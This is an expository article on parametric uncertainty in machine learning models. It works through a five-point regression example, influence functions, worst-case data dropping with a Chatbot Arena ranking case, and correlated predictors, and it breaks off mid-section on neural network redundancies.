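# Parametric uncertainty in machine learning models: how resampling and Bayesian methods reveal unstable learned parameters

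## What it means for a learned parameter to be uncertain

Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about a model's parameters, the numbers that a training procedure sets from a finite amount of data. Had the same source supplied different data, the same procedure would have set different values, and some of the model's predictions would have changed too. Statisticians often call this estimation uncertainty, the term Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) prefer in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. It matters in practice because a prediction is usually a single number, which does not show whether the data determined the parameters behind it very well or hardly at all.

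### Parameters, loss and training

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A simple example is a straight line, which predicts an outcome $y$ from an input $x$ as $a + bx$. Its parameters are the intercept $a$ and the slope $b$. A neural network is a much longer formula that passes the input through layers of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Its parameters, most of which are called weights, can number in the billions.

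Training uses a loss to score the parameter values. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the loss for one example as the difference between the model's prediction and the label, the recorded outcome for that example. When the outcome is a quantity, people commonly square the difference. The goal of training is to find the parameter values with the lowest average loss over the training data. Algebra gives these values in one step for a line, while a network requires an algorithm that starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the loss.

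The purpose of minimising loss on the training data is to get low loss on new examples. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard set-up, in which each training example is an independent draw from an unknown probability distribution over inputs and outcomes, called the training distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, nobody can compute the average loss over it, so training minimises the average loss over the available examples instead. The parameter values that do best on those examples will normally differ from the ones that would do best on the whole distribution, so the fitted model is, in the paper's words, "only an estimate" of the best one.

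### Five points and a line

A data set small enough to check by hand makes this concrete.

| Input $x$ | Outcome $y$ | Prediction of the fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

The fitted line comes from least squares, the method that minimises the sum of the squared differences. The inputs average 3 and the outcomes average 4, so the slope is

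$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i - 3)(y_i - 4)}{\sum (x_i - 3)^2} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9,$$

and the intercept is $4 - 0.9 \times 3 = 1.3$. The squared differences add up to 1.90. Dividing by 3 (five points less two fitted parameters) gives the residual variance, 0.633, which estimates how widely outcomes scatter around the line.

The line with slope 1 and intercept 1 passes exactly through three of the five points and misses the other two by one unit each, so its squared differences add up to 2.00. The least-squares line's total is 1.90, which makes its slope of 0.9 the best guess from this sample, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence against a slope of 1. If the source really had slope 1, with outcomes scattering around the line by a little under one unit, these five points would be an ordinary sample from it.

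Gruber and colleagues also note that even when the model has exactly the right form, a straight line with normally distributed noise, fitting it to a finite data set generally does not recover the true slope and intercept. More data tends to shrink this error but does not reduce the scatter of outcomes around the line.

### Two ways to describe the uncertainty

A frequentist statistician treats the true slope as a fixed, unknown number and the data as random. If we drew five new outcomes at the same five inputs and fitted a line again, thousands of times, the distribution of the slopes would approximate the sampling distribution. For a line with independent noise of constant variance, a formula estimates the standard deviation of this distribution from a single data set. This estimate is the standard error of the slope, which here is $\sqrt{0.633/10}$, or about 0.25. For models without such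 a formula, analysts can use the bootstrap, which imitates new data sets by resampling the one they have.

If the noise is also normal, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.10 to 1.70. It is this wide because three spare data points give only a rough estimate of the noise, and the calculation allows for that. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) explains that the 95% refers to repeated draws of the data, with the procedure producing an interval that contains the true value in at least 95% of them. The interval from 0.10 to 1.70 either contains the true slope or doesn't, and frequentists assign no probability to whether it does.

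A Bayesian holds the data fixed and spreads belief out over the parameters. The starting belief is the prior, $p(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the observed data $D$ under each setting and rescales the result, so that it is again a probability distribution:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

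The result is the posterior, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of its probability. A Bayesian can therefore say that the slope lies inside the interval with probability 95%, which is what most people want a confidence interval to mean. But that statement depends on the prior, and there is no general guarantee about how often such intervals would contain the true value over repeated data sets.

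For the five points, a conventional flat prior (uniform over the intercept, the slope and the logarithm of the noise variance) gives a 95% credible interval identical to the confidence interval, from 0.10 to 1.70, although the two statisticians mean different things by it. A prior that favours slopes near zero would pull the posterior towards zero but would not change the sampling distribution of the least-squares slope. The prior matters less as data accumulates, and Haußmann and colleagues describe the conditions under which the two kinds of interval eventually coincide, one of which is that the model has the correct form.

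Both intervals depend on the assumption that the relationship is a straight line. If it is actually curved, neither interval will reliably widen to account for that. The intervals also don't give the range of the next outcome, because an outcome at $x = 3$ would still scatter around the line even if we knew the true slope and intercept.

### Other reasons a prediction can be wrong

That remaining scatter is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome that remains even for someone who knows the true relationship. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and parametric uncertainty is one part of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Heads and tails are equally likely, and studying the coin further will not improve the forecast. A person who does not know whether "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but can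 find the answer in a dictionary.

Epistemic uncertainty has several sources besides the parameters. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, split it by a chain of comparisons. Write $h_B$ for the best possible predictor, $h^*$ for the one that the training recipe would approach with unlimited data, $\hat h_n$ for what it gives with $n$ examples once one has averaged away the randomness of training, and $\hat h_{n,\gamma}$ for a single network from a single training run. Then

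$$\hat h_{n,\gamma} - h_B = \underbrace{(\hat h_{n,\gamma} - \hat h_n)}_{\text{training randomness}} + \underbrace{(\hat h_n - h^*)}_{\text{data variability}} + \underbrace{(h^* - h_B)}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

Data variability comes from having drawn one training set rather than another. It accounts for all the parametric uncertainty in the five-point example, because least squares always returns the same line for the same data. A network's final weights also depend on its random starting weights and the order in which it receives the data, so two training runs on identical data produce different weights. Huang and colleagues point out that this training randomness would persist even with infinite data. Refitting a network on new data with a new random seed therefore mixes both effects, and separating them requires a deliberate design. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025)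 describes one such design, which trains a group of networks, identical except for their seeds, on each of many resampled data sets.

A model is misspecified when it cannot express the true relationship or makes assumptions that the relationship violates. If we fit a straight line to a curve that flattens out at large $x$, unlimited data would determine the best slope exactly, but the predictions would still be off. Huang and colleagues regard this gap as usually negligible for very wide networks, which can approximate any continuous function. Gruber and colleagues dispute that argument as a general claim because it requires every relevant input to be available and measured without error, which is not the case in many applications.

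People may also use a model under conditions that differ from those that produced its data. Haußmann and colleagues list this shift as a further source of epistemic uncertainty. Collecting more data under the old conditions does not remove the shift, and whether an uncertainty estimate rises in response depends on the method used to compute it.

Authors classify these uncertainties differently. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) counts the variation caused by training randomness as aleatoric, on the ground that its causes are inherently random, while Haußmann and colleagues and Huang and colleagues count it as epistemic. A review chapter, *Machine Learning* (2025), notes that "epistemic" in machine learning usually refers to the parameters after training, whereas physicists tend to use it for their understanding of the underlying physics. "Approximation uncertainty", Hüllermeier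 and Waegeman's term for the gap between the fitted model and the best one of its kind, can also be confusing, because statisticians commonly use "approximation error" for misspecification.

Some of the disagreement is substantive. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observes that with good enough measurements of the throw, the coin flip becomes a physics problem that one could learn from data, so its uncertainty becomes epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, not a property of the data. Haußmann and colleagues accept this for coins and dice but make an exception for radioactive decay, where standard quantum mechanics allows no finer description that would restore certainty. Researchers can still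 use the split for a fixed model with fixed inputs, but two papers' figures for "epistemic uncertainty" may not measure the same thing.

### From uncertain parameters to uncertain predictions

Given a distribution over parameters, each plausible setting yields its own prediction, and the question is how much these predictions differ. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the two usual measures side by side. One rests on the law of total variance:

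$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{noise in the outcome}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{uncertainty in the parameters}}.$$

The noise term is the spread of outcomes under each parameter setting, averaged over the settings. The parameter term is the spread of the mean predictions across settings.

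If we treat the noise variance as known and equal to 0.633, again with a flat prior on the intercept and slope, the height of the line at $x = 3$ has variance $0.633/5 = 0.127$. The total predictive variance is then 0.760, and uncertainty in the parameters contributes a sixth of it. Standard deviations don't add this way, since they are 0.80 for the noise and 0.36 for the line, but the total is 0.87, not 1.16. This is why Gruber and colleagues warn that the width of a prediction interval does not divide into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, even for linear regression.

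The other measure suits predictions that are probabilities. It uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. The measure takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions:

$$I(y;\theta \mid x) = h\big(\mathrm{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) - \mathrm{E}_\theta\big[h(p_\theta)\big],$$

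where $p_\theta$ is the probability that setting $\theta$ gives. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, meaning the amount that learning the label would be expected to reveal about the parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used it to choose which examples to label next. It is large where individual parameter settings give confident answers that contradict one another.

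Suppose two parameter settings are equally plausible, and for some input one gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each setting's own prediction has an entropy of $h(0.9) = h(0.1) = 0.47$ bits, so the mutual information is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If both settings give 0.5 instead, the average and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information is zero. A user who sees only the averaged prediction cannot tell the two cases apart. The variance decomposition also differs between them. The total variance is 0.25 in both, but the parameters contribute 0.16 of it when the settings disagree and none when they agree.

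Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy version on an artificial problem in which the noise varied with the input. They drew 750 inputs, dense in some regions and sparse in others, and fitted a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights. The mutual information was high where data was scarce. Total uncertainty did not distinguish those regions, because it also rises where outcomes are noisy.

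*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives the choice between variance and entropy from the loss function: variance is the right measure of total uncertainty under squared error, and entropy is right under the logarithmic loss common in classification. The paper also warns that mutual information only estimates how much predictive uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer et al., 2022) questions whether mutual information is an appropriate measure of epistemic uncertainty at all.

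Both calculations also depend on which parameter settings are included. In the example above, an approximate method that found only the setting with probability 0.9 would return zero bits of mutual information, even though the data would be the same and the opposite answer just as plausible.

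## How a change in the training data moves the parameters

Removing the point (4, 4) from the five-point data set raises the slope of the fitted line from 0.90 to 1.03. Removing (5, 6) instead lowers the slope to 0.80. Refitting the line is enough to check these changes, but refitting a large network for every training example would take far too much computation. The influence function estimates such changes from a single fit. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) traces the function from Hampel's work on robust statistics in 1974 and Cook and Weisberg's on regression diagnostics in 1980 to its revival for machine learning by Koh and Liang in 2017.

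### The influence of one example

Give each training example a weight $w_i$, so that training minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$, where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$. Setting every weight to 1 gives the original data, and setting one weight to 0 removes that example. Write $\hat\theta(w)$ for the parameters that minimise the weighted loss. At the minimum the gradients of the individual losses cancel out:

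$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i\big(\hat\theta(w)\big) = 0,$$

where $g_i$ is the vector of derivatives of $\ell_i$ with respect to the parameters.

This equation must continue to hold when one weight, $w_j$, changes. A small increase in $w_j$ adds a little more of $g_j$ to the sum. It also moves the parameters, which changes every gradient, and the two effects have to cancel:

$$g_j + H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_j} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_j} = -H^{-1} g_j.$$

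Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The result, minus the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient, is the influence of example $j$ on the parameters. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) derives it in this way for any estimator that solves a smooth equation of this kind, provided that the Hessian is invertible. Removing an example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted shift is $+H^{-1}g_j$. The chain rule then gives the resulting shift in a prediction, or in anything else computed from the parameters.

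The inverse Hessian makes the shift large in directions of low curvature. Along an eigenvector $v_k$ of the Hessian with curvature $\lambda_k$, the influence is $-(v_k^\top g_j)/\lambda_k$. When the total loss rises slowly in a direction, the parameters must move far before the other examples' gradients balance the change in example $j$'s weight.

With half the squared difference as the loss, the Hessian for the intercept and slope of the five-point line is

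$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 15 \\ 15 & 55 \end{pmatrix},$$

with curvatures of 59.2 and 0.85. In the high-curvature direction the intercept and the slope rise together, which lifts the line away from all five points. In the low-curvature direction the slope falls by 0.28 for every unit that the intercept rises, so the line pivots around $x = 3.6$ and stays close to the data. A gradient of the same size moves the parameters 70 times as far in this second direction. The ratio depends on how one writes the model, since measuring the input from its mean of 3 would make the curvatures 5 and 10 for exactly the same line. Along a direction with no curvature at all, the Hessian has no inverse and the formula breaks down.

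### Leverage and the leave-one-out formula

For the slope of a fitted line, the influence works out as

$$\frac{db}{dw_j} = \frac{(x_j - \bar x)\, e_j}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2},$$

where $e_j$ is the residual, the outcome minus the prediction. For (4, 4) this is $1 \times (-0.9)/10 = -0.09$, so the predicted slope without that point is 0.99. For (5, 6) it is $2 \times 0.2/10 = 0.04$, which predicts 0.86. The point (3, 5) has the largest residual of all, but it sits at the mean input and has no influence on the slope. Removing it only lowers the whole line by 0.25.

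Both predictions go in the right direction but not far enough, because the Hessian in the formula still includes the example that we are removing. Without that example the total loss is less sharply curved, and the parameters move further. For least squares an exact correction exists, which is to divide the predicted shift by $1 - h_j$. The quantity $h_j$ is the leverage of the example, the amount by which the fitted line at $x_j$ rises when the outcome $y_j$ rises by one unit:

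$$h_j = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_j - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}.$$

| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | Slope predicted by influence | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| (2, 3) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (3, 5) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (4, 4) | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| (5, 6) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The uncorrected estimate is worst for the two end points. A point with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, which keeps its own residual small. The line fitted to all five points misses (5, 6) by 0.2, but a line fitted to the other four misses it by 0.5.

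In logistic regression, which predicts a probability, the curvature changes as the parameters move, and no exact formula gives their new values. A Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining examples, gives a close approximation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) credits Pregibon with observing its accuracy in 1981, but notes that each new group of removed examples requires another matrix inversion. To reduce computation, the paper computes the Newton step for each example separately and adds the results. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) also divides this sum by the share of examples kept. In its experiments, which included a logistic regression on 65,536 synthetic examples, the divided sum and the full Newton step were substantially more accurate than the other two estimates, especially for larger removals.

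### From influences to a covariance

A new sample from the same source would contain more of some kinds of example and fewer of others, which is much like giving the existing examples random weights. If each weight varied independently with a variance of 1, every example would contribute its squared influence to the variance of the parameters. Adding up these contributions gives an estimate of the covariance matrix:

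$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(\hat\theta) = \sum_i \big(H^{-1}g_i\big)\big(H^{-1}g_i\big)^\top = H^{-1}\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top\Big)H^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich estimate because two copies of the inverse Hessian enclose the products of the gradients. The infinitesimal jackknife uses the same calculation. If a line is the correct model and the noise has constant variance $\sigma^2$, the middle part averages $\sigma^2 H$ and the estimate reduces to $\sigma^2 H^{-1}$, which gives the ordinary standard error. The sandwich estimate is still usable in large samples when the noise varies with the input.

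This estimate can be badly off in small samples. The five influences on the slope are 0.04, 0.01, 0, −0.09 and 0.04. Their squares sum to 0.0114, giving a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.25 from the ordinary formula. The estimate is smaller because the largest residual happens to fall at $x = 3$, where it has no effect on the slope, and because the end points pull the line towards themselves, which shrinks their residuals.

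### Typical changes and worst-case changes

A standard error describes how far an estimate typically moves under random sampling. One can also ask whether a few examples, chosen for their effect, could overturn a conclusion. Broderick and colleagues give practical reasons for asking. Survey teams fail to find some people, records go missing non-randomly, and policymakers apply results to populations that differ from the one studied.

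Checking every small subset is impractical. A data set of 400 observations has more than a billion subsets of four, and at one second per refit, checking them all would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead compute the influence of each observation on the quantity of interest, such as the sign of an effect. They sort the influences and add up those that push most strongly toward reversing the conclusion, until the predicted change is large enough to reverse it. Then they refit the model once without those observations. If the conclusion reverses, the refit proves that removing them is enough to reverse it, even if the approximation used to choose them was rough.

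A trial of microcredit in Mexico that covered about 16,500 households illustrates the method. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. The influences predicted that removing one household would raise the estimate by 4.95, and refitting without it gave a positive effect of 0.40. Since the original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, its sign was never well established. Removing 15 households had a more worrying result, because it produced a statistically significant effect of 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

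Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Let $\Delta$ be the change that would reverse the conclusion and $\hat\sigma$ the standard error multiplied by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. According to the approximation, dropping a share $\alpha$ of the data can reverse the conclusion when

$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma} \le T_\alpha,$$

where $T_\alpha$ depends on $\alpha$ and on the shape of the distribution of influences. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and normally distributed influences it is about 0.027, and it does not shrink as $N$ grows. The corresponding threshold for a 95% confidence interval is $1.96/\sqrt N$, which does shrink. With a million observations, an estimate at $0.01\hat\sigma$ would be ten standard errors from zero, yet dropping the right 1% of the data would change its sign. This can happen even when the model is correct and the data contains no outliers.

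These two facts are compatible because random sampling would almost never leave out exactly those observations. Worst-case dropping measures how much a conclusion depends on a small part of the data, not how probable any outcome is. Broderick and colleagues recommend using it alongside standard errors, and advise researchers to treat a fragile result as less likely to hold in other populations rather than discard it. Some of the results they examined held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

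The search can also miss fragile results. Suppose we look for the two points whose removal raises the slope of the five-point line the most. Only (4, 4) has a negative influence on the slope, so the method drops only that point, which gives a slope of 1.03. But dropping both (4, 4) and (5, 6) leaves (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), whose slope is 1.5. The method misses this pair because removing (5, 6) by itself lowers the slope, a problem statisticians call masking. The approximation also gets worse as more points are dropped, though *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene-expression data, points out that a conclusion that takes many deletions to reverse is not a concern.

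### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a public platform where users send a prompt to two language models and vote for the better answer. The platform ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and sets

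$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that leads by one unit has a 73% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so the platform fixes the score of one reference model. The fitted scores make the recorded votes as probable as possible. A tie counts as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote counts twice. This is a logistic regression in which the scores are the parameters and the votes are the training data. The gradient for a vote is proportional to the difference between the outcome and its predicted probability, so a vote for a weak model over a strong one has an unusually large influence.

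Huang, Shen and colleagues test the top $k$ places by pairing each model inside the top $k$ with each model outside it, starting with the pairs closest in score. For each pair, they compute every vote's influence on the difference in scores, drop the votes that contribute most to the leader's margin, and refit. The test takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for a data set of about 50,000 votes.

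Dropping 2 of the 57,477 human votes, or 0.0035%, changed the top model. Two versions of GPT-4 held the first two places. The paper is inconsistent about which one led, but its appendix shows both votes as losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, so dropping them can only have moved that version up past GPT-4-1106-preview. GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to two models ranked far below it: Vicuna-13b, on a question about packaging Python code, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, on one about C++ projects for a student's CV. When the researchers showed the answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, it picked the GPT-4 answer both times. Dropping three votes changed which models were in the top five.

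They ran the same check on other leaderboards and on two sports data sets, and compared it with dropping a random 1% of the votes 100 times.

| Data | Judge | Votes or games dropped to change first place | Share | Random 1% drops that left first place unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% | 77% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% | 100% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 100% |
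| Vision Arena | human | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% | 100% |
| Webdev Arena | human | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 100% |
| Search Arena | human | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% | 100% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% | 100% |
| MT-bench | human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 100% |

The two-vote result mostly reflects a near tie. Randomly deleting 1% of the votes also changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, so ordinary sampling uncertainty left first place undecided. When the researchers removed every match involving the second-placed model, they had to drop 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to drop 63, still only 0.1% of the votes. The other arenas better illustrate the difference between typical and worst-case changes. In Webdev Arena, no random deletion changed the leader, but deleting 18 chosen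 votes did.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, which places one model below another only when their bootstrap confidence intervals do not overlap. Under this ranking, changing the set of models in first place took 29 votes, or 0.05%. MT-bench was much less fragile under both rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges may explain this, but they did not test either factor separately. Rankings based on human judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on language-model judges.

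### Where influence functions fail in deep networks

Influence functions suit linear and logistic regression because the loss normally has a single minimum, and fitting reaches it. A large network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the Hessian may therefore have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which leaves the classical formula undefined.

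To get around this, practitioners replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, an approximation that has no negative curvature, and add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The shift along a direction with curvature $\lambda_k$ is then proportional to $1/(\lambda_k + \lambda)$ instead of $1/\lambda_k$. Adding a damping of 1 to the five-point Hessian would shorten shifts by 2% in the high-curvature direction and by 54% in the low-curvature direction. Damping therefore makes the calculation possible, but it understates movement most in the directions that the data determines least.

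Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of influence functions in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They retrained several kinds of network 20 times, each time without one randomly chosen example, and compared the actual change in test loss with the change that influence functions predicted. On a set of handwritten digits, the correlation for a small fully connected network was −0.55 when they retrained from the original starting weights and 0.22 when they continued from the trained weights. For ResNet-20, an image network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.02. Correlations from only 20 removals are imprecise, but these give no sign that the estimates predict the effect of retraining.

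The same estimates closely matched the solution of a different problem, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function:

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac1N\sum_i D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac1N\,\ell_j(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta^s$ stands for the trained parameters, whether or not training has finished, and $f(\theta,x)$ for the network's output. The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training data, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third, which comes from the damping, keeps the parameters close to where they were. The correlations with this target were 0.98 for the fully connected network and 0.81 for ResNet-20. Influence functions in networks estimate how the trained model would change if it were made to fit one example less well while otherwise staying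 much the same. Bae and colleagues argue that this estimate is good enough for finding mislabelled examples. But it is a poor guide to parametric uncertainty, which concerns the model that training on other data would have produced.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the damped Gauss–Newton version to large language models, and researchers still use the same target. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates for groups of examples against the proximal response rather than retraining. Influence estimates from methods of this kind still don't match the effects of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review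 from November, concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents a different method that does predict the results of retraining. It treats the whole training run as one function from the example weights to the final model, without using the Hessian. With the initial parameters and data order fixed, an algorithm works through the run from the last step to the first and adds up how each example's weight affected the result. This gives the exact derivative, even if the loss has several minima or training has not converged.

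To test it, they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, where earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions were less accurate when they removed as much as 20% of the data, because the method extrapolates linearly from the full data set.

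For each test example, the method needs three to five times as much computation as training the model. It also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, which many standard recipes do not. One remedy is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the calculation then ignores the effect of data used before that. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed when there are many test examples. One backward pass can measure the influences on any weighted combination of predictions, so they measure the influences on a few well-chosen combinations and use those to estimate the influences on individual predictions. On an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, this outperformed the existing alternatives across a range of amounts of computation.

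Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random seed, so their predictions isolate the effect of the data on one particular network. Describing the training recipe in general would require averaging over seeds. Their tests also removed examples at random, so high accuracy on those tests does not guarantee that the method would find the few examples whose removal changes a network the most. Masking can make the sum of individual influences wrong for a group of examples, even when each influence is exact.

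## Why unstable parameters need not mean unstable predictions

Removing the point (3, 5) from the five-point data set leaves the slope of the fitted line at 0.90. Now give each example a second input, $z$, that almost copies $x$, like the reading of a second thermometer hanging next to the first. For the five examples in order, let $z$ be 1.24, 1.88, 2.76, 3.88 and 5.24, which gives it a correlation of 0.99 with $x$. Fitting $y = a + b_1x + b_2z$ by least squares, with and without (3, 5), gives these results:

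| Data | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_1+b_2$ | Prediction at $x=4,\ z=4$ | Prediction at $x=4,\ z=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five points | 1.50 | −0.60 | 0.90 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Without (3, 5) | −0.49 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Both coefficients change sign, but their sum stays the same, so the prediction hardly changes where $x$ and $z$ are close. In the data, they never differ by more than 0.24. At $x = 4$, $z = 2$, where they differ by much more, the prediction falls by 4.3.

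### Correlated predictors

Suppose two predictors have correlation $r$ and the same sum of squared deviations from their means, $S$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance. Either predictor on its own would have a coefficient with variance $\sigma^2/S$. With both in the model, the variances are

$$\mathrm{Var}(b_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{S}\cdot\frac{1}{1-r^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(b_1+b_2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{S}\cdot\frac{2}{1+r}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(b_1-b_2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{S}\cdot\frac{2}{1-r}.$$

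At $r = 0.99$, the variance of each coefficient is 50 times that of a single coefficient when the predictors are uncorrelated. The variance of the difference between the coefficients is 200 times that baseline, but the variance of their sum is only 1.005 times it. The examples contain plenty of evidence about what happens when both predictors rise together, but almost none about what happens when one rises alone.

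A prediction inherits this pattern. If the two inputs lie at distances $u$ and $v$ from their means, the height of the fitted surface has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{S}\left[\frac{(u+v)^2}{2(1+r)} + \frac{(u-v)^2}{2(1-r)}\right].$$

The bracketed expression equals 1.005 when both inputs are one unit above their means, and 200 when one input is one unit above its mean and the other is one unit below.

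*Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (Tsao, 2018) analyzes a classic data set of 13 cement samples, where the amounts of four ingredients predict the heat the cement gives off. The model accounts for 98% of the variance in heat, yet none of the four coefficients differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. Two of the ingredients, tricalcium silicate and dicalcium silicate, have a correlation of −0.97, so samples with more of one had less of the other. Raising the first by half a unit and lowering the second by half a unit adds an estimated 0.327 to the heat, with a standard error of 0.024. Raising both by half a unit, a change almost never seen in the samples, adds an estimated 0.183, with a standard error of 0.716.

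The predictions behave in the same way. At the average of the samples, the prediction has a variance of 0.46. The variance is 5.3 at a point outside the range of the samples that still follows their correlations, and 1,689 at a point that breaks the correlations. Even very close to the average, a small mismatch between the ingredients raises the variance to 7.4. When the predictors are correlated, distance from the data is therefore a poor guide by itself to the variance of a prediction.

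### Different weights, same function

Collecting more data would eventually determine both coefficients, because $S$ keeps growing even if the correlation stays at 0.99. For some models no amount of data is enough. Suppose we write the slope of the line as a product of two parameters, giving the model $y = a + uvx$. The line fits the data best when $uv = 0.9$, but $u = 0.9$ and $v = 1$ give exactly the same line as $u = 3$ and $v = 0.3$. Parameters are identifiable when different values always give different predictions, so $u$ and $v$ are not identifiable, although their product is.

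Neural networks contain many such redundancies. A hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by incoming weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the output by an outgoing weight before passing it on. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

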